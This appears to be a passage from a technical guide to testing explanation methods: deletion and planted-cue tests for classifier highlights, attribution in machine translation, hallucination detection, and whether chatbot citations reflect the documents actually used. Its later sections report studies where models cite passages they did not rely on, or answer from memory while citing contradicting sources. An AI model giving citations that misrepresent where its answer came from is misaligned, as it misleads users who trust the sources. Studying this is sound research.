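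They conclude that sufficiency measures the effect of the surrounding words, and propose calling it "contextual impact". Part of their result may be due to arithmetic, because their film-review example uses the probability of the correct label. When the model gets a text wrong, that probability starts low and can't fall much further. But their interpretation also follows from the definition, since sufficiency is the comprehensiveness of everything outside the highlight. A score near zero can mean that the other words have no effect, or that their effects cancel out.

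The same human highlights also scored mostly positive with BERT and mostly negative with ModernBERT. Larkfield can use sufficiency to compare two methods on the same classifier and messages, but a score of 0.2 has no fixed meaning.

### Texts unlike anything in the training data

The most serious flaw in these tests is that they run the model on damaged text. Keeping only the top two words of the kettle message might leave "not close", which no customer would send as a complaint. The classifier still returns a probability, but that probability may reflect how odd the fragment is. LIME and Kernel SHAP also compute their scores from fragments like this, so a good result on a deletion test could mean only that they predict how the classifier reacts to fragments.

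Many implementations replace the word with a placeholder to keep the length of the text stable, but this can make the test less able to separate good rankings from random ones. When Delaunay replaced words in the sentence pairs with "[MASK]", a symbol absent from the underlying models' pretraining, the comprehensiveness of Kernel SHAP fell from 0.658 to 0.584, while that of the random ranking rose from 0.195 to 0.297. The placeholder disrupted the models whichever word it replaced, so the gap between the two rankings shrank from 0.46 to 0.29. However, Kamp and colleagues got similar sufficiency scores from deletion and masking, so the size of the problem varies between models and has to be measured.

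One reply is to retrain the model. In a method called ROAR, researchers remove the top-ranked words from the data, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far its performance drops. Because the new model was trained on text with gaps, a drop means that the removed words carried information about the label. But the result describes the new model, not the original. If "not" disappears from every training message, the new classifier may learn to rely on "but", and its accuracy may hold up even though the original classifier depended on "not". Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since comparing two methods and a random ranking, with five different fractions of the words removed, requires fifteen training runs.

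Another method keeps the original model and replaces words so that the text still reads naturally. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* describes ReAgent, which scores a token by swapping in plausible alternatives and measuring the change in the output. In "the lid does not close", "not" could become "still", "now" or "barely". A customer might write any of these sentences, but the score then measures how much "not" matters compared with the words that replaced it. The choice of alternatives affects the score, because "barely" keeps the complaint and "now" removes it.

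*ICE* (2026) compared deleting words with replacing them with retrieved text, and found that the choice sometimes changed the verdict on an explanation. For GPT-2 on Hindi text, the faithfulness score was 65.4% with deletion and 68.8% with replacement. For Llama 3.1, replacement lowered the scores to 35.1% in Hindi and 37.3% in Chinese, which *ICE* classes as "anti-faithful".

An engineer can also train a model to handle missing words by randomly replacing words in the training text with a placeholder, which the model learns to treat as carrying no information. Madsen and colleagues credit a 2024 paper with doing this while fine-tuning existing models, and they build it into pretraining for their own. Larkfield trains its own classifier and could do the same, but this would produce a slightly different classifier, and the engineer would have to check its accuracy again. Masked text would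 then be a fair test of the scores, though they might still fail it.

When a classifier is already in use, the practical choice is to run the test twice, once deleting the highlighted words and once replacing them with words that fit naturally. If the highlights beat a random ranking both times, the result is unlikely to be due to one particular way of altering the text.

### Planting a cue

With real messages, nobody knows in advance which words the classifier used, so an engineer can create a case where she does know. She copies the classifier, adds a meaningless word such as "velvet" to some of the training messages, labels all of those messages negative, and trains the copy. If adding "velvet" to a cheerful message now changes its label to negative, "velvet" caused the change, and a scoring method should rank it first.

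Researchers have to check that a model uses a planted cue before they judge a method by whether it highlights that cue. Delaunay planted cues in the models' instructions instead of their training data and found that the smallest model followed only 34% of the planted rules, while the four larger ones followed between 88% and 97%. A method shouldn't be penalized for failing to highlight a cue the model ignored, so the audit scored the methods only on cases where the model followed the rule.

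When there was a single code word, every method ranked it first every time, and removing it cut the probability of the planted label from about 0.98 to below 0.01. A decoy that the instructions mentioned but that had no effect misled leave-one-out in about 4% of cases and never misled the other methods. Redundant cues were much harder for leave-one-out and LIME. When any one of three code words was enough to produce the planted label, the three top-ranked words included 64% of the code words under leave-one-out, 57% under LIME and 100% under Kernel SHAP.

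The random ranking found 40% of the code words in that test and none in the test with two interchangeable words. This large difference suggests that the ranking was based on few distinct random orders, so a repeat of the test should use more. With two interchangeable code words, the ordinary deletion test still ranked the methods in the same order as their success at finding the words. Comprehensiveness was 0.464 for leave-one-out, 0.620 for LIME and 0.722 for Kernel SHAP.

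Although failing the test is strong evidence against a method, passing it removes only one reason for doubt, because planted cues are simpler than most of what a classifier learns. A method that finds "velvet" might still misjudge how the classifier weighs "quickly" against "does not close".

### Why human highlights are a different test

The method that best matches the words a person would mark can still do worst on comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues measured both on the same film reviews. Attention agreed best with the human marks, scoring 0.417 compared with 0.259 for a random ranking, while LIME scored only 0.280. On comprehensiveness, LIME came first and attention last of the three methods.

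Delaunay's sentence pairs show a milder version of this. At least two of three annotators had highlighted 59% of the top words chosen by leave-one-out, compared with 57% for Kernel SHAP and 22% for a random ranking. Yet Kernel SHAP had higher comprehensiveness than leave-one-out.

Without seeing the model, the annotators marked the words that justify the correct label. If Larkfield's classifier has learned that messages mentioning a lid are usually complaints, the faithful highlight for the kettle message is "lid", but it would be scored as a mistake if the annotator had marked "does not close". Agreement with people therefore measures how plausible the highlights are. It becomes useful once other tests have shown that the highlights are faithful, because a mismatch then points to a fault in the classifier.

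The artificial medical notes have the same limitation. The program that wrote them recorded which sentences determined the correct level of urgency, but the model might still reach that level from other words. Delaunay therefore added arbitrary code words with no medical meaning.

### A procedure for Larkfield

The engineer can test her highlights in an afternoon or two if she keeps the design small:

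1. Collect about 200 messages that the classifier did not train on, including some with negation and some with sarcasm.
2. Score the words with two methods that have different weaknesses, such as leave-one-out and Kernel SHAP.
3. Make ten random rankings of the words in each message.
4. Delete the top one, two and five words under every ranking, and record the fall in the log-odds of the original label as well as its probability. For 200 messages this takes 7,400 runs of the classifier, on top of the runs needed for the scores. Repeat a sample with natural replacements.
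5. Plant one cue in a copy of the classifier, confirm that it controls the label, and see where each method ranks it. Then repeat with two interchangeable cues in the same message.

The pattern of results matters more than any single score.

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods find the cue but do no better than random on real messages | The classifier spreads its evidence over many words, or its label hardly depends on the text | Delete more words at once, and check the output for an empty message |
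| Both methods do well on deletion but miss a cue that controls the label | The deletion scores may reflect damaged text | Don't show the highlights to anyone until the cause is clear |
| Leave-one-out misses interchangeable cues and Kernel SHAP finds them | Redundancy hides words from single deletions | Use Kernel SHAP for messages that repeat a complaint |
| Random deletions also cause large drops | The edit itself disturbs the classifier | Switch to natural replacements |
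| Deletion and natural replacement favour different methods | The ranking of the methods depends on the edit | Report both results, and rely only on words that both edits support |
| The highlights pass every test but look absurd | The classifier relies on the wrong evidence | Repair the training data, not the explanation |

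## Explaining why a sentence was translated as it was

A translation is harder to explain than a sentiment label because it is a series of decisions instead of one. In symbols, the probability of a translation y of T tokens, given a source sentence x, is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁, …, y_(T−1), x)

Researchers call the tokens already produced the prefix.

Suppose an engineer at Larkfield gives the translator "The charge on my account is too high" and gets "Die Gebühr auf meinem Konto ist zu hoch". A full attribution is a matrix with one row for each German word, containing a score for every English word and every earlier German word. The first row has 8 scores and the last has 15, for a total of 92, compared with 8 for a sentiment label on the same sentence. Few people can work out the reason for a translation from 92 scores, so it helps to ask why the model produced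 one particular word instead of one alternative.

### Why this word and not another

"Charge" can mean a fee ("Gebühr" in German) or an electric charge ("Ladung"). The engineer changes the English sentence and records the probability of each German noun as the next word after "Die". The figures are invented.

| Source sentence | "Gebühr" | "Ladung" | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge on my account is too high | 0.92 | 0.04 | 3.14 |
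| The charge on my battery is too high | 0.10 | 0.80 | −2.08 |
| The charge on mine is too high | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| The charge on my account is too low | 0.90 | 0.06 | 2.71 |

The log ratio is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Replacing "account" with "battery" changes it by about 5.2 and reverses the translator's preference, while replacing "high" with "low" changes it by only 0.4. Of the words she tried, "account" determines which of the two nouns the translator prefers.

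The swap exaggerates the effect of "account" alone, because "battery" also pushes the translator towards "Ladung". The version with "mine" is closer to neutral. Compared with that version, "account" raises the log ratio by about 2.4 and "battery" lowers it by about 2.8.

The engineer has to force the translator to start with "Die" every time, because otherwise a changed source might produce a different first word, and she would be measuring two changes at once. If the tokeniser splits "Gebühr" into pieces, she multiplies the probabilities of the pieces.

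The explanation also depends on which alternative "Gebühr" is compared with. "Betrag", which means amount, would fit the complaint too, but it is masculine and needs the article "Der". After "Die", say "Gebühr" has a probability of 0.92 and "Betrag" 0.001, a log ratio of 6.8. If the engineer forces the translation to start with "Der", the probabilities become 0.01 and 0.70, and the log ratio drops to −4.2. So the translator chose "Gebühr" over "Ladung" because of "account", and over "Betrag" because it had already written "Die". The engineer can look for the cause of "Die" by running the same test one word earlier.

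### Attention as word alignment

Most dedicated translation models have an encoder that reads the source and a decoder that writes the translation, drawing on the encoder's output through cross-attention. Cross-attention gives every output word a set of weights over the source words. People often read those weights as an alignment, a list of which source word corresponds to which translated word.

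Attention weights do a poor job of matching translated words to source words. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) compared alignments based on the weights with human alignments of 508 German-English sentence pairs. They used the second-to-last layer of a six-layer model because earlier work had found that this layer tends to learn alignment. The alignment error rate, which is zero for a perfect match, was 47.7% for raw attention weights and 38.8% for the team's own measure, which also counts what each position passes on.

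Much of the error is systematic. The decoder often puts a large weight on the marker for the end of the source sentence, whatever word it is producing. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work in which the information stored at that marker and at the final punctuation was close to zero. A weight of 0.6 on a list of numbers with an overall size of 0.05 contributes 0.03, while a weight of 0.2 on a list with an overall size of 1 contributes 0.2, so the smaller weight can matter more. Ferrando and colleagues also found that attention to the end marker rises when more information comes from the prefix. They suggest that the decoder uses the marker to skip the source when source information isn't needed, as might happen with a particle or the last piece of a word.

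More concentrated attention seems to align better in English-German translation. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (Mishra, 2024) reports this relationship but gives no correlation coefficients, so its strength is unclear.

Even a perfect alignment would not show why the translator chose "Gebühr". A person would link it to "charge", but that link would be just as correct if the translator had written "Ladung". The translator chose between them based on "account", which aligns with "Konto". Alignment error therefore tests plausibility, as agreement with human highlights does for a sentiment label.

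### How much comes from the source

A translator that relies too heavily on its prefix can write fluent German that has little to do with the English. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this balance by adapting a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the predicted token and divides that score among the inputs of each layer, working backwards, without changing the total. After scaling, the shares for each output token t add up to one:

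R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

The source share of the first token is 1 because there is no prefix yet. Voita and colleagues averaged the shares for later tokens over 1,000 English-French sentence pairs of equal length and found that the source share falls as the translation gets longer. It drops sharply for the end marker, since whether the translation stops depends heavily on what the model has already written.

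They then replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated French sentence. The source share fell at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was a single token. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally relied more on the source. So did models exposed to faulty prefixes during training, which supports the idea that translation models rely too little on the source partly because they normally train only on correct prefixes.

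The exact shares depend on choices in the method. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions, so their results can't show that a word made the output less likely. They chose this setting because heatmaps that included negative contributions showed no reasonable patterns. That was a judgement of plausibility, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

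Ferrando and colleagues' method, ALTI+, estimates the source's and the prefix's shares in individual predictions. At each attention step, the output is roughly a sum of parts, one from each input position, and parts closer to the output get larger shares. Suppose the output is (3, 1), made up of (2, 1) from the source and (1, 0) from the prefix. The distance from each part to the output is the sum of the absolute differences, which is 1 for the source and 3 for the prefix. Subtracting these distances from the output's size, 4, leaves 3 and 1, so the shares are 75% and 25%. ALTI+ multiplies such shares along every path through the layers and adds up the results.

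In a Spanish-English example, the resulting matrix shows "Williams" depending on the earlier "Mr." and "for" depending on "thanks". Across many sentences, the source share was much lower when the model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the other direction.

ALTI+ cannot explain why the translator chose "Gebühr" over "Ladung". It stops before the last step, where the model turns its activations into a probability for each word, so its scores are the same whichever alternative the engineer asks about. It also leaves out the decoder's feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately between attention steps. Ferrando and colleagues checked the method against human alignments and against translations they had deliberately disrupted. Neither check shows whether removing a word with a 30% share would have a large effect, so the engineer still needs the replacement test.

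### Detecting invented translations

A translation can be fluent but unrelated to its source. One model turned a German fragment about verified documents into "It's just that I'm not sure what I'm saying." Researchers call such outputs hallucinations, and a low source share is an obvious warning sign.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* on 3,415 German-English translations, which earlier researchers had selected from 1.8 million as likely to be faulty. Professional annotators had judged 323 of them to be hallucinations. For each translation, the team used ALTI+ to calculate the source share of every output token, then averaged the shares. They compared this average with a simpler signal, the average log-probability that the model gave its output tokens.

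The table shows precision when each detector is set to catch 90% of the hallucinations. A precision of 67.4% means about two in three warnings are correct. LaBSE is a separate model that compares the meaning of the source and the translation.

| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 12.5% | 67.4% |
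| LaBSE | 25.9% | 70.3% |

Using the source share more than doubled the precision for translations that were entirely invented, but didn't improve it when all hallucinations were counted together. Dale and colleagues suggest this is because the share is averaged over all the words in a translation. If 17 words have a source share of 0.60 and three invented words have 0.20, the average is still 0.54. An engineer who suspects that part of a sentence is invented can check each word's share instead. Nearly one translation in ten in this test was a hallucination, so precision would be lower on ordinary messages, where hallucinations are rarer.

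In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) built a hallucination detector from token contributions. On English-Chinese and German-English translation, it outperformed the quality-estimation models they tried.

A broader test weakened the case for source shares. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators annotate the output of a 600-million-parameter multilingual model in 18 translation directions. On average across directions, log-probability was more reliable than the source share. A detector based on unusual attention patterns, which had done well in earlier German-English work, was close to chance. The team had used several detectors, including log-probability and source share, to choose which translations to annotate, which may have affected the comparison. Even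 so, a result from one language pair doesn't necessarily hold for others.

Contributions were more useful for finding omissions. The team reversed the calculation to measure how much each source word contributed to the whole translation, and this was the best detector of missing content. If a customer writes that the lid does not close and the kettle smells of burning, but the English translation mentions only the lid, the words about the smell should have low contributions.

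Larkfield translates between German and English and has the model's weights, so it could use log-probability as a first filter and the source share as a second. Neither shows that the source had no effect. To test that, the engineer can keep the suspicious translation fixed and recalculate its log-probability with an unrelated source sentence. If the value hardly changes, the source did little to produce the translation.

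### Ranking the methods with a student model

Attribution methods often give different matrices for the same translation, and nobody has a correct matrix to check them against. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used simulatability to evaluate the methods. They reasoned that if a matrix captures how one model links source and translation, it should help a second model produce the same translation.

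The researchers took matrices from a trained "teacher" model and inserted them into the attention of an untrained "student". The student trained on 220,000 sentence pairs per language, and at test time it received the source sentence and its matrix. They tried adding the matrix to the student's attention scores, multiplying the two, averaging them, and replacing the scores with the matrix. Multiplication usually worked best.

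The table gives the BLEU scores for multiplication. BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how much the words and phrases of a translation overlap with those of a reference translation. All translations are into English. The teachers are Marian-MT, with about 74 million parameters, and mBART, with about 610 million.

| Matrix given to the student | German, Marian-MT | French, Marian-MT | Arabic, Marian-MT | German, mBART |
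|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 26.1 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 39.0 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 51.4 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 32.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 28.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 28.4 |
| Saliency | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 28.4 |
| Input × gradient | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 28.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 24.9 |

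Value Zeroing, a form of ablation inside the model, blanks the information that one token passes through attention and measures how much the numbers at another position change. It ranked first or close to first for both teachers. Attention did less well with mBART, which puts high weights on the last source token. Attention also lowered the German score slightly when the researchers used any operation other than multiplication.

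Random matrices reduced the German score to 23.0, so the gains came from the content of the matrices. The methods also ranked in broadly the same order when the student had to reproduce the teacher's translation instead of a human one. In this test, attention raised the German score from 54.6 to 75.4, and Gradient SHAP raised it to 59.7.

These gains are too large to be improvements in translation. The researchers calculated each matrix from the source and the finished target translation, then gave it to the student at test time, so it contained information about the answer, such as which source words mattered for each successive target word. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores only to compare the methods with each other.

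The comparison can also mislead, because a matrix may score well when a student of this design can use it easily, even if another matrix describes the teacher more accurately. The researchers tested a related idea by training another model to reconstruct the matrices. The better this model recovered the three highest-scoring source words for each target word, the more the matrix had helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. They take this to explain why some methods are more useful. It is also a reason to doubt that the ranking measures faithfulness, because a matrix that a similar model can easily reproduce may not describe the teacher correctly.

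The gains in the table came from inserting the matrix into the encoder, which normally relates source words only to each other. Inserting it into cross-attention, which relates target words to source words, usually made the translations worse. "Input × gradient" and "layer gradient × activation" are the same calculation at different layers of the teacher, but they scored 33.7 and 37.7 on German. The study left out LIME and similar methods because they would have taken too much computation.

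For Larkfield, the results are a good reason to try Value Zeroing, but a weak reason to trust attention.

### When a general language model translates

If Larkfield used its chatbot to translate, the instruction, the source and the translation so far would all be in one sequence. Most chatbots have no separate encoder, so they have no cross-attention to examine and no built-in division between source and prefix. The instruction is also a third possible cause of a word choice. A prompt that starts "You translate for a shop that sells batteries" might be enough to turn "charge" into "Ladung" even when the source sentence suggests the other meaning.

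The contrastive test still works if the engineer runs each version many times and counts the nouns, as she would count labels. If "Gebühr" appeared in 19 of 20 runs with "account" and 3 of 20 with "battery", the source word would clearly affect the translation. She would then keep the source fixed and remove the sentence about batteries from the instruction.

With an open model, she could also look for the components responsible. She would run the "account" and "battery" sentences, save the activations from both, and copy the output of one attention head or layer from the first run into the second. Suppose that, in the invented example above, this moved the log ratio from −2.08 to 0.53, halfway back to 3.14. That component would then carry a large part of the information that separates the two meanings. It might do the same for other languages, since models can share concepts between languages.

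Detecting invented translations may matter more with translation systems based on large language models. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) state in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* that these systems are at higher risk of hallucinating than traditional ones.

### Written explanations of translation errors

A general language model can also write an explanation of a translation mistake. Suppose a support agent writes, "Your battery has arrived. The charge on your account is too high", and the German translation uses "Ladung" for "charge". Asked what went wrong, a chatbot might answer: "'Ladung' is an error, because 'charge' means a fee here. The word 'battery' in the previous sentence misled the translator." This answer contains a claim about the error and a claim about its cause, which need different tests.

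An evaluator can check the chatbot's claim about the error by comparing the words it identifies, and the type of error it names, with those marked by professional translators. Under the *HalOmi* guidelines, for example, annotators ask whether the source word and the wrong word belong to the same category of meaning, whether they have a semantic connection, and whether there is a reasonable theory of how one led to the other. They count the word as a hallucination only if all three answers are no. "Ladung" is therefore a mistranslation, and an explanation that called it invented would be wrong.

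Agreement with experts doesn't show that an explanation has the cause right, because the experts see only the source text and the translation. A chatbot explaining another system's translation usually has no more information than they do. The engineer can test its claim by replacing "battery" with "parcel" in the first sentence. If the probability of "Ladung" falls from 0.70 to 0.05, the explanation was right about the cause. If it falls only to 0.68, something else led to the error, and rewriting the sentence about the battery won't fix it.

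## Tracing a chatbot's answer to the documents it was given

A customer asks Larkfield's chatbot how long she has to send back a kettle. A search program compares her question with short passages already cut from Larkfield's documents and picks the five that match best. The system numbers these passages and adds them to the prompt, along with an instruction to end every sentence with the number of its source. The chatbot replies, "You can return it within 30 days [2]." Passage 2 comes from the returns policy.

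The model generates the "[2]" in the same way as the "30", although the citation looks like a record of where the answer came from. At the end of the sentence, the model computes probabilities for the next token, which could be an opening bracket or a full stop. No part of the system checks which passage affected the earlier words. Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for passages that match it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that these citations are unfaithful by design, because the answer existed before the system chose them.

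### Support and use

A passage given to a chatbot can support a sentence in its answer even if the chatbot didn't use the passage to write it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful only if the passage also had a causal effect on it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite a passage that happens to agree. A model that relied on the passage would give the same output, so you can't tell from a single answer whether the model used the passage.

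Checking whether a source supports an answer is easier, because a person can read the passage, but users rarely open the pages a chatbot cites. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten search-connected models on 11,200 questions from specialist web forums. A language model judged that 30.6% of about 761,000 citations distorted their source, with rates for individual models ranging from 12.3% to 44.9%. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample. The tested models search the open web, so these rates may not apply to a chatbot that uses a few approved documents.

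When the cited passages don't support an answer, either the answer or the citations may be at fault. *Citation Failure* (2025) separates wrong answers, which no passage could support, from right answers with incomplete citations. Many chatbot replies contain nothing a reader can check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed recorded conversations and found that 31.9% of replies appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

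### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a passage just because it contained the right words. They used Command R+, which was trained to answer with citations. After it had answered a question from five passages, they took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when they had chosen it at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

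These rates include citations that the model would have given anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted phrase. When a citation anywhere in the answer counted, the control rate was 100% for passages that the first answer had already cited, so a high rate with the phrase was not evidence that the phrase had any effect. They then counted only citations attached to the matching sentence. By this measure, planting four words in a relevant but uncited passage led the model to cite it in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

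In one of these cases, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, even though the article was still in the prompt.

They also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to search for information and answer correctly. The study found no detectable improvement in how faithfully these versions cited, though it could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points. This is unsurprising, because the training rewarded correct answers and, for one version, good search steps, but never the choice of citation.

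Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of their main result. The planted words are in the passage, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The experiment also can't show where the answer came from. In the Joker example, the model may have taken the name from the article both times and changed only the citation.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for what causes it to cite a document. They asked simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations between the two runs, as in the translation test for "Gebühr", and measured how much more likely the model was to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, than a full stop. Copying the activations at "Uganda" in the question could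 restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Activations at the answer word were not among the most important.

They concluded that a process matching names between the question and the document helps determine whether the model cites, and that this process may run alongside the one that produces the answer. Consistent with this, strengthening the components involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the accuracy of the answers. The evidence comes from one model and mostly from one-fact questions. If Larkfield's chatbot works similarly, it might cite the returns policy because the customer's question and the policy both mention returning a kettle.

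### Removing passages at random

To find out which passages affected an answer, an engineer can remove some of them and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this context attribution. Their method adapts LIME, which deletes random words from a message, to the text in a prompt:

1. Split the retrieved text into d parts, usually sentences.
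2. Make n versions of the prompt, keeping each part with a probability of one half.
3. For each version j, compute the probability that the model would generate the original answer, and convert it to log-odds, yⱼ.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which parts are present, by choosing b and the weights w to minimise

Σⱼ (yⱼ − b − Σᵢ wᵢvᵢⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here vᵢⱼ is 1 if version j contains part i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is the score for part i. The last term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which makes the model sparse. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

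In one example, 32 versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The number needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only slowly with the total number of sentences. Attribution with 32 versions takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same runs can be used to explain every sentence of the answer.

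In a deletion test by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, their method with 32 versions matched or beat rankings based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention did nearly as well on Llama 3 8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, which is another reason not to rely on it.

The method can miss indirect effects. Suppose the chatbot writes, "You have 30 days. That means until 14 June." When the engineer scores the second sentence, the first stays in place, so the model can still work out the date after she removes the policy. The policy then gets a low score, even though the date depends on it.

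Larkfield's engineer gets only text from the chatbot, so she would have to count answers over repeated runs. Testing 32 versions 20 times each would take 640 runs. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer runs. It removes one passage at a time and compares the wording and citations of each new answer with those of the original. With ten passages, this takes eleven runs, including the original.

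In Faizan and Alharthi's worked example, removing one of the cited passages had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output noticeably. A change of wording counts as an effect in this method even if the meaning stays the same. They also set their threshold at the median score or higher, so passages with quite small effects can count as influential. The example shows that citations and measured effects can differ, but not how often they do.

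### When two passages give the same answer

The engineer asks about the kettle 100 times with all five passages and gets "30 days" 90 times. Without passage 2, she gets it 87 times. The estimated probability of that answer falls from 0.90 to 0.87, a drop of only 0.3 in log-odds. This 3-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. All the figures for this question are invented.

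Passage 4, from a page of frequently asked questions, may also contain the 30-day limit, so she could be wrong to conclude that the chatbot ignored the policy and added the citation afterwards. Suppose the chatbot can get the limit only from these two passages, and either one is enough. Its probability of answering "30 days" is then 0.90 with either passage or both, and 0.10 with neither. The table compares the resulting log-odds with the best linear fit without the penalty.

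| Passages in the prompt | Actual log-odds of "30 days" | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and FAQ page | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Policy only | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| FAQ page only | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Neither | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero, as it did for "broken" and "useless". The linear fit gives each 2.2. This correctly shows that both are relevant, but wrongly predicts that removing either one would lower the log-odds by 2.2. If five passages repeated the limit, each would score only about 0.3, because it would make a difference only when the other four were missing. On average, one of 32 random versions would omit all five.

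Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to fail when many parts of the text repeat the same information. They suggest testing the fitted model on a few versions of the text that were not used to fit it. Here every prediction is wrong by 1.1, so this check would reveal the problem. The engineer can then remove the policy and the FAQ page together.

### Changing 30 days to 14

Suppose the FAQ page doesn't mention the limit, and the chatbot still answers "30 days" 87 times in 100 when the policy is removed from the prompt. The model could have learned this answer in training, since many shops allow 30 days. It could still have used the policy when the policy was in the prompt.

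To find out, the engineer changes "30 days" to "14 days" in the policy and asks again. If the chatbot still answers "30 days", it is answering from memory and its citation is unfaithful. If it answers "14 days", its answer depends on the policy, and the removal test missed this because the model gave the same number from memory once the policy was gone. If Larkfield ever shortens its returns period, a chatbot that answers from memory will keep telling customers they have 30 days.

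In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this kind of test on six open models, mostly by changing dates in retrieved Wikipedia passages. Of the answers they could classify, 1.2% came from memory for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 13.3% for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B. The highest rate was 15.7%, for Llama 3.1 8B. These models are much smaller than most commercial chatbots, so the rates don't indicate what Larkfield would find.

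The rate also depends on how plausible the new value is. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. So the engineer should use 14 days rather than 400. She also has to change the number everywhere it appears in the retrieved text, including titles. Abbas and colleagues left the titles unchanged in an earlier version of the experiment, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

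In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answers gave both the altered value and the original, and objected to the source. Larkfield's engineer should count such answers separately, because both the passage and the model's memory influenced them.

Citations did not show which answers had come from memory. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of answers from memory, about as often as for answers that followed the passages. Automatic checks of whether the passages supported the answers did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. Abbas and colleagues' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That may be true of ordinary answers, but in this experiment the cited passage contained a different date, so the failure must be partly due to checks that missed the contradiction.

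Measuring the effect of removing each passage was only slightly better, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the passages scored higher, averaging 0.79, but was still not accurate enough to act on. As in the returns example, removal mainly shows what the model can answer without the documents.

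The engineer should change the fact itself, not the name of its source. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, replaced the name of a precedent in extracts from US court decisions with "Doe v. Roe" and asked models to choose the correct legal holding again. The choice changed in at most 21.7% of cases. This suggests the name had little effect, but a model could properly reach the same answer from the rest of the extract, which remained. Renaming Larkfield's returns policy "Document 7" would be similarly uninformative.

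### From memory to training data

If the chatbot keeps answering "30 days" after the change, the next step would be to look for the source in its training data. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open models for passages that match parts of an output word for word. It might find "within 30 days" in text from thousands of shop websites.

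A match shows only that the model could have learned the phrase from that page. If thousands of pages contain the same words, removing one would probably change nothing, for the same reason that removing one of two matching passages from the prompt has no effect. A page might also have influenced the answer without sharing any exact wording with it, for example if the page gave the limit as "one month".

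A causal test would compare models trained with and without particular examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method, datamodels, which fits a linear model to predict how an output changes when different training examples are left out. This requires training many models, each on a different subset of the data, which would be far too expensive for a large chatbot. Larkfield can't use either approach on its rented chatbot because the supplier doesn't publish the training data.

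## Finding what in a prompt shaped a generated text

Larkfield's chatbot also drafts apologies for support agents to send. A manager notices that many drafts offer a discount nobody asked for, and wants to know why. The engineer can't track a label's probability, because a draft has no label, and two drafts from the same prompt may have almost no sentences in common.

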